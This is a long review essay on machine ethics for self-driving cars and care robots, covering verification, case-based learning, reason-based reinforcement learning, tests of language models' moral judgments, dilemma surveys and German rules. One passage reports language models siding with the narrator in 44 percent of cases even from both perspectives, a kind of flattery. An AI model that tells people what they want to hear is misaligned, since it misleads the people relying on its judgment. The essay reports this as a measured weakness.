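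*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes how Dennis and others rebuilt the consequence engine so that a model checker, a program that examines every state a system can reach, could verify its ethical choices. In the example with the hole, each of the four actions has a danger rating for the person from 0 to 10. That gives 11⁴ = 14,641 possible sets of ratings, and a computer could confirm for every set that the robot never chooses an action more dangerous to the person than it has to. With 30 actions there are more than 10³¹ sets, so engineers would need a general proof instead of a complete search. This difficulty of scaling up limits formal methods in practice.

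Such a proof takes the ratings as given. According to *Formal Raising* (2026), verification can establish that a machine selects the most ethical plan available under a specified policy. It can't show that the policy is right. A verified governor would allow the attack beside the taxi if its table permitted it, and a verified car would keep 32 meters from the car ahead if a regulator had chosen that distance. The proof also doesn't apply when a sensor misses a child or the road is more slippery than the model assumes.

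*Formal Raising* proposes applying ethical verification throughout an AI system's development. That could catch violations earlier, but people would still have to agree on what to verify. Some researchers have suggested checking a policy by comparing the machine's choices with an ethicist's, though the result would then depend on which ethicist is chosen.

### What cars on the road use

Much less is publicly known about the rules used in commercial vehicles. *Vision Zero* (2019) describes RSS, which Mobileye designed, as a "safety seal" on a self-driving car's decisions. It also presents a variant that would brake early to help human drivers. This shows that a large supplier meant to use RSS in products, but not which cars use it now or with what parameter values. The evidence for the risk-sharing planners comes from simulations.

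When a Waymo car entered a flooded lane in San Antonio, its software had recognized the hazard, so a prohibition like those in Arkin's governor would have kept the car out. Waymo's software may have other prohibitions, but this one was missing or ineffective. Coverage of Waymo's recalls describes what the cars did but not the rules or weights behind their actions, so outsiders can't tell how the software balances a passenger's time against a road worker's safety.

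### Moral decisions or safety limits?

Choosing a following distance of 32 meters over 40 is a moral decision, even if a manual lists it as a safety setting, because the distance affects other people's interests and norms apply to it. A regulator or an engineer makes that decision, and the car only carries it out, much as Moor's cash machine pays out the right amount without any idea of honesty.

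The other designs are harder to classify. Conference slides from PT-AI set out Moor's scale, which runs from machines that merely have ethical effects to "full ethical agents" that make moral judgments and justify them. Arkin's governor represents prohibitions and reasons from them, so it is arguably explicitly ethical. Geisslinger's planner compares one person's risk with another's in situations for which nobody chose a response in advance. Neither design can question the values it works with, and both fall well short of full ethical agency.

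Whether the gap is only a safety limit or also a moral choice hardly matters to a pedestrian about to cross, who needs the car to stop. It matters more when people ask for evidence that a car deserves their trust. Measurements of how reliably the car keeps the gap support performance trust, and they are enough if the gap is only a safety limit. If it is also a moral choice, people need to know who chose it, whose injuries and delays they counted, and how to object. A company can avoid those questions by calling the gap a technical parameter.

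Supporters of the reliance view can accept this, because it leaves the moral decisions with people who can answer for them. Kuipers can also accept it as a way to make cars follow norms that people already know how to express, but he would object that engineers can't write down enough of these norms. A fixed check works for a danger that engineers foresaw, such as a car that brakes suddenly. A flooded lane or a police officer's hand signal needs its own rule or its own place in the risk estimate, and the engineers have to think of it before the car encounters it.

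## Learning from cases and deciding at several speeds

Kuipers wants machines to learn from examples how to handle dangers that engineers haven't foreseen. In the 2018 article, Kuipers writes each example, or case, as ⟨S, A, S′, v⟩. S is a situation, A is the action someone took in it, S′ is the resulting situation, and v is a moral evaluation, such as good or bad.

Cases vary in how much detail they hold. A car's current camera footage is the most detailed kind, a stored memory of last week's drive is less detailed, and a story in words is less detailed still. Kuipers's example is a fight in which one person kills the other. The story of Cain and Abel conveys that this is bad with few particulars, and "Thou shalt not kill" does so with none. A case with less detail matches more situations but supports fewer distinctions. A rule is therefore a case with nearly all the detail removed, so one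 system can hold both.

Lawyers and theologians reasoned from cases long before computers existed. *Case Repositories* (2023) traces the method to the common law, where principles emerge from decided cases, and to casuistry, which examined the circumstances of each case instead of strictly applying a theory. Later scholars rejected casuistry partly because it was easy to manipulate. Someone who chooses which old case a new one resembles can often determine the verdict, and so can the designers of a machine that reasons this way.

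### From a ball to a rule

Kuipers mentions a ball that bounces into the street from between parked cars. The ball can't hurt anyone, but a good driver slows down at once because a child may be chasing it. Suppose a car has never encountered a ball and has only two relevant cases in memory.

| | Plastic bag | Child steps out | Ball (now) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small object on the road | Yes | No | Yes |
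| Person in view | No | Yes | No |
| Parked cars alongside | No | Yes | Yes |
| Action | Keep going | Brake hard | ? |
| Result | Nothing happens | Child is unhurt | ? |
| Evaluation | Good | Good | ? |

The ball differs from the bag in one feature and from the child in two, so the car retrieves the bag case and keeps going, and a child runs out after the ball. Both stored cases are accurate and correctly evaluated, but the car relies on a misleading similarity.

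If engineers gave parked cars three times the weight of the other features, the ball would be 3 steps from the bag and 2 from the child, and the car would brake. But it would also brake for every bag that blew out from between parked cars, because such a bag has the same three features as the ball. To tell them apart, the car needs another feature, such as whether the object is a toy. So engineers make moral judgments when they choose and weight the features, before the car has learned anything.

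*Social Practices* (2022) gives a similar example. A stored trip to work matches today's, except that the driver was late on the earlier one. A machine that copied the earlier action would rush for no reason. Since one detail can change the right action, the paper concludes that a machine needs a very large collection of cases.

Even a good match usually needs adapting. Suppose the car has a case in which it was going 30 km/h and stopped for a ball within 20 meters by braking at 1.7 m/s². If it is now going 50 km/h when it meets a ball and brakes at the same rate, it will still be going 40 km/h after 20 meters. To stop in that distance, it has to brake at 4.8 m/s². Physics provides a formula for this adjustment, but there is no such formula for adapting a case about one resident's secret to another's.

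After the event, the car has time to work out whether it acted well. Suppose a child follows a ball one time in 20, and we rate the harm of braking as 1, for delay and discomfort, and the harm of hitting a child as 1,000. Not braking then has an expected harm of 50, so the car should label it bad even on the 19 occasions when no child appears. If the car judged only by what happened, it would label 19 of every 20 such cases good. If it then chose what to do by following the majority of three of these cases picked at random, it would brake for a ball less than 1 percent of the time.

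Kuipers leaves open whether "before" and "after" situations are enough to describe a morally significant action. In this example they aren't, because the evaluation also depends on what could have happened.

Over time the car might store cases with a ball, a scooter and a kite, in sun and rain. Kuipers proposes treating a cluster of similar cases as labeled examples from which the machine learns which features affect the evaluation. Here the toy and the hidden space matter but the weather doesn't, so the car can keep a rule to slow down when a toy comes out of a place it can't see into. This rule would also cover a skateboard, which the car has never encountered. It would miss a dog with its owner running behind, so the car would need new cases to correct the rule.

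### Three theories at three speeds

Kuipers treats virtue ethics, duty and utilitarianism as parts of one system that work at different speeds.

| When | What the machine does | Ethical theory |
|---|---|---|
| During the event | Matches the situation to cases and rules, and acts | Virtue ethics (cases) and duty (rules) |
| Soon afterwards | Works out whether the action was good, and stores a new case | Utilitarianism |
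| Much later | Turns clusters of cases into rules and learns new concepts | Duty, drawing on the stored cases |

Explanation works at the middle speed, where having to justify a bad decision may lead a machine to detect its mistake. A society's norms change even more slowly.

The division of labor is less strict than the table suggests, because trajectory planners already compare everyone's risks while the car is moving.

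A more serious problem is that review comes too late to protect the first child. A car that learned only from its own experience would have to endanger people to learn what is dangerous. Where serious harm is possible, a car has to learn first from simulation and from the other sources Kuipers allows, instruction and observation.

Kuipers calls his design a high-level sketch, and the article reports no program or experiment. He leaves open several research problems, including which designs for deciding at several speeds would work, how a machine can find the features that matter, and whether it should store moral cases separately from its other skills. The systems other researchers have built since then each cover only part of the design.

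### A robot that consults a carer's cases

In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) simulated a robot that reminds a resident to take her medicine. She postpones the reminder, then acknowledges it, but doesn't take the medicine. The robot can alert a care worker, record the missed dose or remind her again. Its rules include obeying the resident and reporting her if she acknowledges a reminder but skips the dose.

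For each option, the program checks these rules and estimates the effect on the resident's wellbeing and autonomy. It also retrieves the three most similar cases from a collection judged by a practitioner with more than ten years in elder care. A "character" setting determines how much weight the robot gives to wellbeing and autonomy and how much risk it accepts. The robot may break a rule only if the retrieved cases support doing so and the result fits its character setting.

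Ramanayake and Nallur tested four robot characters in six situations. When missing a dose could be fatal, as with insulin, all four alerted the care worker. They responded differently when the resident missed a dose of a painkiller for the first time. A robot that put autonomy first and accepted risk eventually only recorded the missed dose, while one that put wellbeing first alerted the care worker. A cautious robot that valued autonomy kept reminding the resident.

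Two ethicists rated the robots' behavior from 1 to 5, and their 48 ratings average 4.1. The lowest was a 2, for a robot that kept nagging a resident about a medicine of little importance. But the ethicists took each robot's character, rules and expert cases into account, so the ratings partly measure whether a robot behaved consistently with its settings. One ethicist gave two robots only a 3 for following the expert's opinion in one situation, having expected robots with such a strong preference for autonomy to override it.

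A single case can also mislead the retrieval method. A case at distance 0.1 or less gets a weight of 10, and a more distant one gets a weight of 1 divided by its distance. One very close case therefore outweighs two cases at distance 0.25, which have a weight of 4 each. The close case can decide the outcome even if it lacks an important detail, such as the resident's reason for refusing. The robot does log which cases it used and how close they were, so a care worker could find the case responsible.

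The robot combines rules, consequences and cases, as Kuipers recommends, but it uses all three at once. People do the slow work, with a care worker reviewing the log several times a week and experts updating the cases. The simulation therefore supports the idea of mixing ethical theories but doesn't test Kuipers's division by speed. Ramanayake and Nallur say they deliberately simplified the simulation and don't intend it for real use.

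### Learning reasons from a judge

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Engineers who want such a program to behave morally often put morality into the reward, for example by deducting points for harm. Dargasz's master's thesis at Saarland University, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), keeps morality separate from the reward. The thesis builds on *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), which proposed that a machine learn reasons for action from a "moral judge" who accuses it when it violates an obligation.

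The machine in the thesis has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People on the bridge may fall into the water, or the machine may push them in by colliding with them, and they drown unless it pulls them out. It learns as follows:

- It starts with no moral rules, so it carries on with its delivery while someone drowns.
- The judge tells it that it should have rescued the person, and that the reason was that someone was in the water.
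- It adds the rule "if someone is in the water, rescue them" and ranks it above the rules it was following at the time.
- From then on, a neural network trained for rescues takes control whenever this rule applies.

The machine handles prohibitions differently, with a filter. Once it has learned not to push people off the bridge, the filter removes any action likely to do so, and the machine chooses whichever remaining action is best for the delivery. If two obligations conflict and it has learned no ranking between them, it picks one at random, so it does not dither as Winfield's robot did.

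Dargasz suggests that a group of the system's stakeholders could act as the judge, but in the tests the judge was a program with fixed rules. The tests took place in simulated bridge worlds, some with random events and one with a larger map. Dargasz reports that the machine learned its reasons from the corrections and acted on them, and that the approach also showed promise when compared with a system using separate moral and task rewards. The experiments show that a machine can recover rules already programmed into its judge. Real stakeholders would be a harder test because they would disagree with one another and sometimes change their minds.

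Because the judge names the reason, one correction can teach the machine what Kuipers's car would have to work out from a cluster of cases. But that correction then applies wherever the same facts hold. Dargasz writes that a machine that has learned to rank rescue above not pushing is "arguably" reasoning soundly when it pushes one person off the bridge to save another. Many people would disagree, and even someone who accepted the ranking would want to know the odds. If the machine had a 30 percent chance of reaching the drowning person, and the person it pushed had a 50 percent chance of drowning, it should expect to lose more lives than it saved, but it would still push because of the ranking. Dargasz acknowledges that the framework neglects consequences and their probabilities, and suggests using expected outcomes to rank reasons in future. That would bring back some of the utilitarian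 review in Kuipers's design.

### Asking a language model

Both systems depend on people to supply moral judgments one at a time. Language models offer another source because their training texts contain a vast number of such judgments. A robot can query a model about what to do in a situation that nobody has stored. Whether the robot should act on the answer depends partly on whether a different description of the same situation would produce the same answer.

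van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They had four models judge each conflict, then changed small details or retold it from another point of view. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested five newer models on 100 scenarios, which included ten pairs that differed only in wording. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reversed the order of the options in ambiguous dilemmas, before and after training a model on moral arguments that it scored itself.

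| Test | What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Small details | 7.5% |
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Point of view | 24.3% |
| Madur | Wording | None or one in ten, depending on the model |
| *Consistency Is Not Validity*, before training | Order of options | 14.3% |
| *Consistency Is Not Validity*, after training | Order of options | 6.6% |

The figure for small details means little, since the models gave a different verdict about 4 to 13 percent of the time when they were shown the same story again. The effect of point of view is more worrying for a care robot, which may hear about the same quarrel from a resident and from her daughter. The instructions mattered even more. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed only how they asked for a verdict, for example by requesting the explanation first, verdicts matched across the structured formats just 67.6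 percent of the time.

*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) reports contradiction rates of up to 78 percent when models had to keep to a single ethical theory. But the study used three small open models. Its questions about each scenario also brought out slightly different moral tensions, so some of the contradictions may be reasonable answers to different questions.

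Consistency isn't enough either. In the training experiment, training halved the effect of reordering, but the model still took the narrator's side from both perspectives in 44 percent of cases, down from 45.3 percent. Putting four well-chosen examples in the prompt, without training, worked better, reducing the effect of reordering to 2.1 percent and this kind of flattery to 26.8 percent.

More thinking time doesn't reliably help models make ethical decisions. Madur's five models all agreed on 79 scenarios, but on the other 21 their agreement was close to chance. Turning on their reasoning modes reduced the disagreement somewhat, but the evidence for this was weak, and models that agree can still be wrong.

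### When the model has a body

A model may also choose differently when it has to act than when it judges a story. *ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) put 12 models in the role of androids in scenes from the video game *Detroit: Become Human*. Nine of the 12 behaved significantly differently when they got the full scene with pictures instead of a short text version, so a good score on written dilemmas is weak evidence of how a robot would behave.

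The models were fairly stable when Li and colleagues reordered the options, with stability scores between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1. GPT-4o mini had the second-highest stability but the lowest score for avoiding harm to humans, 0.37. The harm scores depend on the researchers' ratings. In one scene, an android loses points for refusing to shoot another android, because shooting it would yield information that could protect people. The 12 models also predate the most capable current ones.

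Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, asked four models to decide whom a robot should help first. In one scenario, a hotel robot must choose between evacuating three guests and evacuating one wheelchair user. Over 57,600 decisions, the models followed differences between countries' preferences nearly twice as well in Western languages as in Chinese and Japanese. Asking them to reason first sometimes made this worse, while showing them contrasting examples from different cultures helped most consistently.

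The comparison also has a weakness, because the countries' preferences came from a survey about whom a self-driving car should spare. Someone who would spare the young in a crash might help an old person first in a hotel. Even an accurate model of a country's preferences would reproduce that country's prejudices. If most people in a country favored high-status guests, that wouldn't justify helping the others last.

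All these experiments used text or recorded scenes. In *Multimodal Large Language Models for Real-Time Situated Reasoning*, Abbo, Lenaerts and Belpaeme (2026) used GPT-4o to control a small wheeled robot acting as a vacuum cleaner in a real living room. The robot put off cleaning while someone watched television, started when the person was only using a phone, and held back near a lively dog. These choices are sensible, but the researchers observed only a few situations and didn't score them.

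Despite its title, the paper gives no response times. The robot took ten pictures, one per second, before each decision about whether to clean. That delay is acceptable for cleaning a carpet. Abbo and colleagues tried reasoning models but decided against them because they added more delay.

Madur's figures suggest how long such a delay might be. In their reasoning modes, the models averaged between 33 and 2,639 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer before giving a verdict. At 100 tokens a second, that would take between a third of a second and 26 seconds. The car in the earlier example had 0.05 seconds to choose, and in 26 seconds at 50 km/h it would travel more than 360 meters.

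### A slow model and a fast controller

The obvious solution is to give the model the slow work, which can be writing rules in advance or reviewing decisions afterwards, while a simpler program controls the machine's movements. The vacuum robot already worked partly like this. Its sensors slowed it near obstacles without input from GPT-4o, which only decided whether the robot should be cleaning.

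Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had models write rules for robots. Starting from photographs of homes and offices, the models added hazards such as a chainsaw on a table, proposed good and bad instructions for a robot in that scene, and wrote rules against following the bad ones. The researchers assembled these rules into "constitutions" and had models amend the rules to make them more nuanced. The amendments raised one constitution's agreement with human judgments from 68.7 to 80.6 percent. The best result with any generated constitution was 84.3 percent.

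People would still reject about one judgment in six. The generated constitutions did better than human-written ones, but they may have had an advantage because the same process produced the rules and the test questions.

A language model also receives these rules at the start of its prompt and uses them to check instructions, such as one to leave a kitchen with the stove on. Sermanet and colleagues say work to connect such models to the low-level controllers responsible for safety is still at an early stage.

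Much can get lost in that connection. Suppose a model writes, "Slow down where a child might be hidden." A fast controller can't apply this sentence, so engineers turn it into a limit of 30 km/h whenever a parked vehicle is within 2 meters of the car's path. The limit works on a street of parked cars, but it leaves out the reason for slowing down. As a result, the controller won't slow down for a hedge that could hide a child, and on a freeway it will slow to 30 km/h beside a broken-down truck, with fast traffic behind.

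Information also gets lost in the other direction. If the controller logs a ball as "small moving object," a model that reviews the log can't tell that the car should have expected a child. Engineers could also save the pictures, at some risk to people's privacy. If the model takes two seconds to assess a street, a car at 50 km/h travels 28 meters before the assessment is ready. The model can help choose a speed for the next block, but the controller must be able to brake without waiting for it.

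Dargasz's filter loses less because each learned prohibition directly determines which actions the machine may take. But the machine receives data from the simulation about whether someone is on the bridge, while a real robot would have to recognize this from its cameras.

Engineers should therefore use paired situations, such as a parked van on a side street and a stopped truck on a freeway, to test the controller's version of a rule as well as the sentence a model wrote.

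### Copying judgment and mistakes

A person takes years to develop moral judgment and can't transfer it to anyone else, but a company can copy a robot's memory to another robot in minutes. Kuipers doesn't specify how similar the two robots must be for copying to work, and a difference in sensors alone can cause mistakes. For example, a tall robot might learn to knock at closed doors and enter open ones. A low robot given its memory may mistake an open door for a closed one, or the reverse, if its camera can't see over a cart in the doorway.

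The new place may also differ from the old one. A robot might learn in one nursing home that residents want their families told about every missed dose. In another home, telling the family could breach a resident's confidence. Ramanayake and Nallur's design allows for this, since a home could keep the shared cases and change the robot's character, or add cases of its own.

Copying also changes how errors spread. Suppose each of 1,000 nurses has an independent 5 percent chance of picking up the habit of ignoring mild complaints of pain. About 50 of them will have it, and the other 950 may notice and object. Suppose instead that one robot has the same 5 percent chance, and a company copies its memory into 1,000 others. The expected number of faulty robots is still 50, but either all of them will have the habit or none will. Asking a second robot won't reveal the error, because it learned from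 the same experience.

Robots that use the same language model share its errors, whoever built the robots. A model from another company is a better check than another copy of the same one. When the two models disagree, as Madur's models did on 21 scenarios, the robot should ask a person if there is time.

A mistake copied from robot to robot is easier to remove if it is stored as a case. If every case has a number, a company can find the bad one and delete it from all its robots. But if a robot has drawn a rule from that case, the rule will remain unless the robot recorded which cases it came from. A neural network trained on the case is harder still to correct, because there is no single entry to delete, and the company may have to retrain the network and test it again.

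## Are forced-choice crashes the right test?

People often suggest testing a self-driving car's moral judgment with a forced-choice crash, an imagined accident in which the car can only choose whom to harm. For example, a child runs into the street, and the car must either hit her or swerve into a wall and injure its passengers.

Kuipers calls this the Deadly Dilemma and treats it as a problem of trust. The public has little reason to allow the car on the roads if it would kill the child to save its passengers, and people have little reason to buy it if it would sacrifice its passengers instead.

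### Approving of a car and buying it

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports this conflict in six online surveys of 1,928 people in the United States. In the first survey, 76 percent said it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, 23 percent approved of the sacrifice if it would save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved.

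Participants were less willing to own such a car. In the third survey, they imagined riding with someone else, such as a family member, and rated how likely they were to buy different cars. The median rating was 19 out of 100 for a car that would sacrifice them both and 50 for one that would protect them even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among several algorithms. The one that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but 33 as a program to buy for themselves.

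Bonnefon and colleagues see the same temptation to free-ride as in the public goods game. Suppose a crash involves ten pedestrians and one passenger. Someone who doesn't know which of the eleven she will be has a 1 in 11 chance of dying if the car saves the larger group, and a 10 in 11 chance if it protects the passenger, so she should want all cars to save the larger group. But when she buys a car, she knows she will be the passenger, so she is tempted to choose one that protects her.

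A law could require every car to follow the same rule, but participants disliked that too. Their median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 21 if the government imposed the rule and 59 if it didn't. Bonnefon and colleagues worry that such a law could delay safer cars and so cause more deaths than it prevented. If driverless cars prevented 1,000 deaths a year and the rule prevented five more, a one-year delay would cancel out 200 years of the rule's benefit.

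That argument works only if people would refuse the cars. The participants were considering an imaginary purchase just after reading scenarios in which they died. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) warns against drawing early conclusions from such surveys, which may not reflect the real situation. The surveys also didn't cover the decision robotaxi passengers make, which is whether to take one ride rather than whether to buy the car.

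### Forty million choices

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used a website to collect 39.61 million decisions from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. In each session, visitors saw 13 scenarios in which a car was about to crash, for example because its brakes had failed, and chose which of two groups would die. The groups differed in number, age, sex, fitness, social status and species. The site also varied whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them.

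Visitors most strongly preferred sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones. Visitors only weakly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers.

That gap could mean that every visitor chose the young about three times in four, or that half of the visitors always spared the young and the other half ignored age. A regulator would want to know which, because in the second case half of the visitors see no reason for a car to consider age. Each session had only two dilemmas that focused on age, too few to tell how firmly a particular visitor held the preference.

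Preferences also differed between countries. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in Latin America. In countries with more economic inequality, visitors favored high-status characters more strongly. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that visitors chose to take part and may not represent their countries. They call the results a starting point for public consultation.

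A person may think a car made the right choice and still be afraid to cross the street in front of it, but neither project measured trust. Bonnefon and colleagues asked people what was moral and what they would buy, and Moral Machine participants chose only what the car should do.

### Slowing down before the dilemma

Kuipers objects that the Moral Machine's scenarios start too late, when the car is already going too fast to stop. Earlier, the road narrowed and lost its shoulders, and a careful driver would have slowed down there to leave room for an emergency stop. He calls this moment the upstream decision point. Visitors to the Moral Machine website couldn't choose to slow down, because it offered them only two outcomes, both terrible.

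He also argues that forced-choice crashes are extremely rare, while near misses are far more common. In a near miss, the driver finds a third option and nobody gets hurt. Afterwards, the driver or the car can work out which earlier choice would have avoided the danger. Near misses therefore let a car practice on problems that have a solution.

Kuipers gives no figure for how rare forced-choice crashes are. Awad and colleagues think the frequency is extremely hard to estimate, because drivers who die can't report what choices they had and survivors may not have noticed that they had any. If forced-choice crashes happened once in a billion miles and near misses were 1,000 times as common, there would be a 76 percent chance of no forced-choice crash in the 271 million driverless miles that Waymo has reported, but about 271 near misses. Investigators could learn a good deal about the cars' judgment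 from those near misses.

Some people reply that a forced-choice crash could still happen, so engineers should program the right response. Kuipers answers that by then the car has only bad options, and that a designer's moral task is to make sure it chooses well earlier. He is right about the priority, but this doesn't settle what the car should do in such a crash. If its brakes fail without warning, having driven slowly helps but may not save everyone. The car will do something even if its engineers never considered the case, and the victim's family can ask why they didn't. Having the car stay in its lane may not satisfy the family either, since people tend to blame robots more than humans for doing nothing.

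The public would also have difficulty learning the car's rule from how it drives. Kuipers expects cars to earn trust through everyday conduct, such as obeying traffic laws, signaling their intentions and taking turns. This conduct is good evidence of how a car usually drives. But a rule that applies once in a billion miles would hardly ever affect it, so a courteous car could have any such rule. People would have to learn about the rule from the company or from simulated tests.

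### The same question in small risks

A stronger reply to Kuipers doesn't need forced-choice crashes. Awad and colleagues point out that cars also have to divide risk among people when harm is only possible, which is much more common. Suppose a fleet makes a billion trips a year down narrow streets 200 meters long, with people walking on the right and trucks approaching on the left. Its engineers can choose among three settings, with these invented results:

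| Setting | Pedestrians killed per year | Passengers killed per year | Time per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep right at 50 km/h | 10 | 1 | 14.4 s |
| Half a meter further left at 50 km/h | 4 | 3 | 14.4 s |
| Keep right at 30 km/h | 2 | 0 | 24.0 s |

On nearly every trip nobody gets hurt, and no car ever has to choose between two groups of victims. But if the engineers move the cars to the left, two more passengers and six fewer pedestrians die each year. Bonnefon and colleagues asked people about the same trade-off, but with all the deaths in one crash. In planners that distribute risk, such as Geisslinger's, the designers make this trade-off when they choose the weights.

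Driving at 30 km/h is the kind of third option Kuipers has in mind, and it is better for both groups. A survey that offered only the two positions at 50 km/h would have left it out. But driving at 30 km/h adds 9.6 seconds to each trip, or about 304 years of travel time over a billion trips with one passenger each. That is about 61 years of added travel time for each death prevented compared with moving left.

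Most passengers would probably give up ten seconds for that. But at 10 km/h, each trip would take another 48 seconds, and the fleet would spend more than 1,500 additional years on the road to save at most two more people. Slowing down avoids the choice between two victims, but somebody still has to decide what speed is slow enough, much as somebody has to set the following distances in RSS.

### What Germany decided

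The research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament, describes Germany as an international pioneer in legislation on automated driving. In 2016 the transport minister appointed a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers, industry representatives and others to write ethical guidelines. The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) contains 20 rules, several of them about unavoidable crashes:

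- Designers should keep dilemmas from arising in the first place, for example by making cars drive defensively.
- If harm is unavoidable, a car must accept damage to property or animals in order to prevent injury to people.
- A car must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- Programming that reduces the number of injuries in general may be justifiable, but nobody may offset one victim against another.
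- People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't.

The commission also concluded that engineers cannot program a choice between one human life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question. It wanted a public agency to collect lessons from accidents instead.

The rule on personal features conflicts with Moral Machine participants' preference for sparing the young. Awad and colleagues accept that governments need not follow public opinion, but they predict a strong backlash when a car kills children in such a crash. Legal objections go beyond age. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2019), in *Tod durch Algorithmus?*, notes that allowing algorithms to decide over life and death at all could appear to endorse the idea that human lives have unequal worth. A survey can't resolve that objection, because a majority may hold that idea.

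The rule about numbers seems to contradict itself, since a car that reduces injuries may do so by hitting one person instead of three. The commission explains that nobody knows before a trip who the victims will be. It argues that programming that lowers every road user's risk equally is therefore in everyone's interest, like a compulsory vaccine that harms a few people but protects the population. The commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person in an emergency to save several. Its members couldn't agree about cases where several people are already in imminent danger and the car can only limit how many die.

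On the narrow street, this reasoning favors slowing down, which lowers the risk to both groups. Moving left at 50 km/h prevents four deaths a year overall but triples the risk to passengers, so someone who rides often and rarely walks would be worse off. The commission's argument doesn't justify that setting, even though a utilitarian would prefer it to keeping right at the same speed.

The commission partly answered the original problem of trust. It said society may not oblige passengers to sacrifice themselves, but passengers may not save themselves at the expense of people uninvolved in the risk. A car therefore shouldn't swerve onto a sidewalk to protect its passenger. The usual example, a child who runs into the road, is harder to classify.

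The German government adopted an action plan to implement the rules in August 2017, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the government's bill on driverless vehicles, requires an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If a crash will unavoidably endanger one life or another, the system may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. The bill leaves open the questions Bonnefon and colleagues had asked about whether a car should favor the larger group, or its passengers over pedestrians.

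Another clause, closer to Kuipers's proposal, requires a vehicle's keeper to store data such as speed and position when there is an accident, a near-accident or an unplanned swerve. Investigators could use these records to look for earlier decision points. A committee of the Bundestag recommended passing the bill with amendments, and the law took effect in July 2021. Detailed rules on approving and operating the vehicles followed in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance that lawmakers amended in May 2026.

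### Asking about ordinary driving

Dilemma surveys can show a designer which rules would cause outrage, and in which countries. They also give a reason not to let each customer choose the car's rule, because many people who want other cars to save the larger group would set their own to protect themselves.

Forced-choice crashes are much less useful for deciding what a car should do, because they present every death as certain. The Moral Machine also told visitors exactly who each person in the crash was. Bonnefon and colleagues mention a harder case, in which a car could avoid a motorcycle by swerving into a wall. Suppose hitting the motorcycle would have a 60 percent chance of killing the rider, while hitting the wall would have a 10 percent chance of killing the passenger. Only 23 percent of participants approved of killing a passenger to save one pedestrian, but that doesn't show how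 many would reject a 10 percent risk to the passenger.

Some researchers have made the dilemmas more vivid. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017) had participants steer a virtual car instead of just giving an opinion. But they still faced versions of the trolley problem, so the experiment tested whom they chose to hit rather than how they drove.

In *Future Intelligent Autonomous Robots, Ethical by Design. Learning from Autonomous Cars Ethics* (2021), Dodig-Crnkovic, Holstein and Pelliccione start from practical problems instead. Their list of ethical requirements includes controlling trade-offs between safety and cost, specifying what a machine does when autonomous operation fails, and making data accessible after accidents. The list has no entry for forced-choice crashes. Tolksdorf and colleagues studied ordinary driving, but only in simulation.

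Researchers could survey people about the narrow street, showing some the view from the car and others the view from the sidewalk. They would give everyone the risks and travel times, then ask which speed each person would accept and whether they would trust a car that drove at that speed. If passengers accepted 30 km/h and pedestrians wanted 20, the company would face the same conflict of interests that Bonnefon and colleagues found, but over a setting its cars use on every trip.
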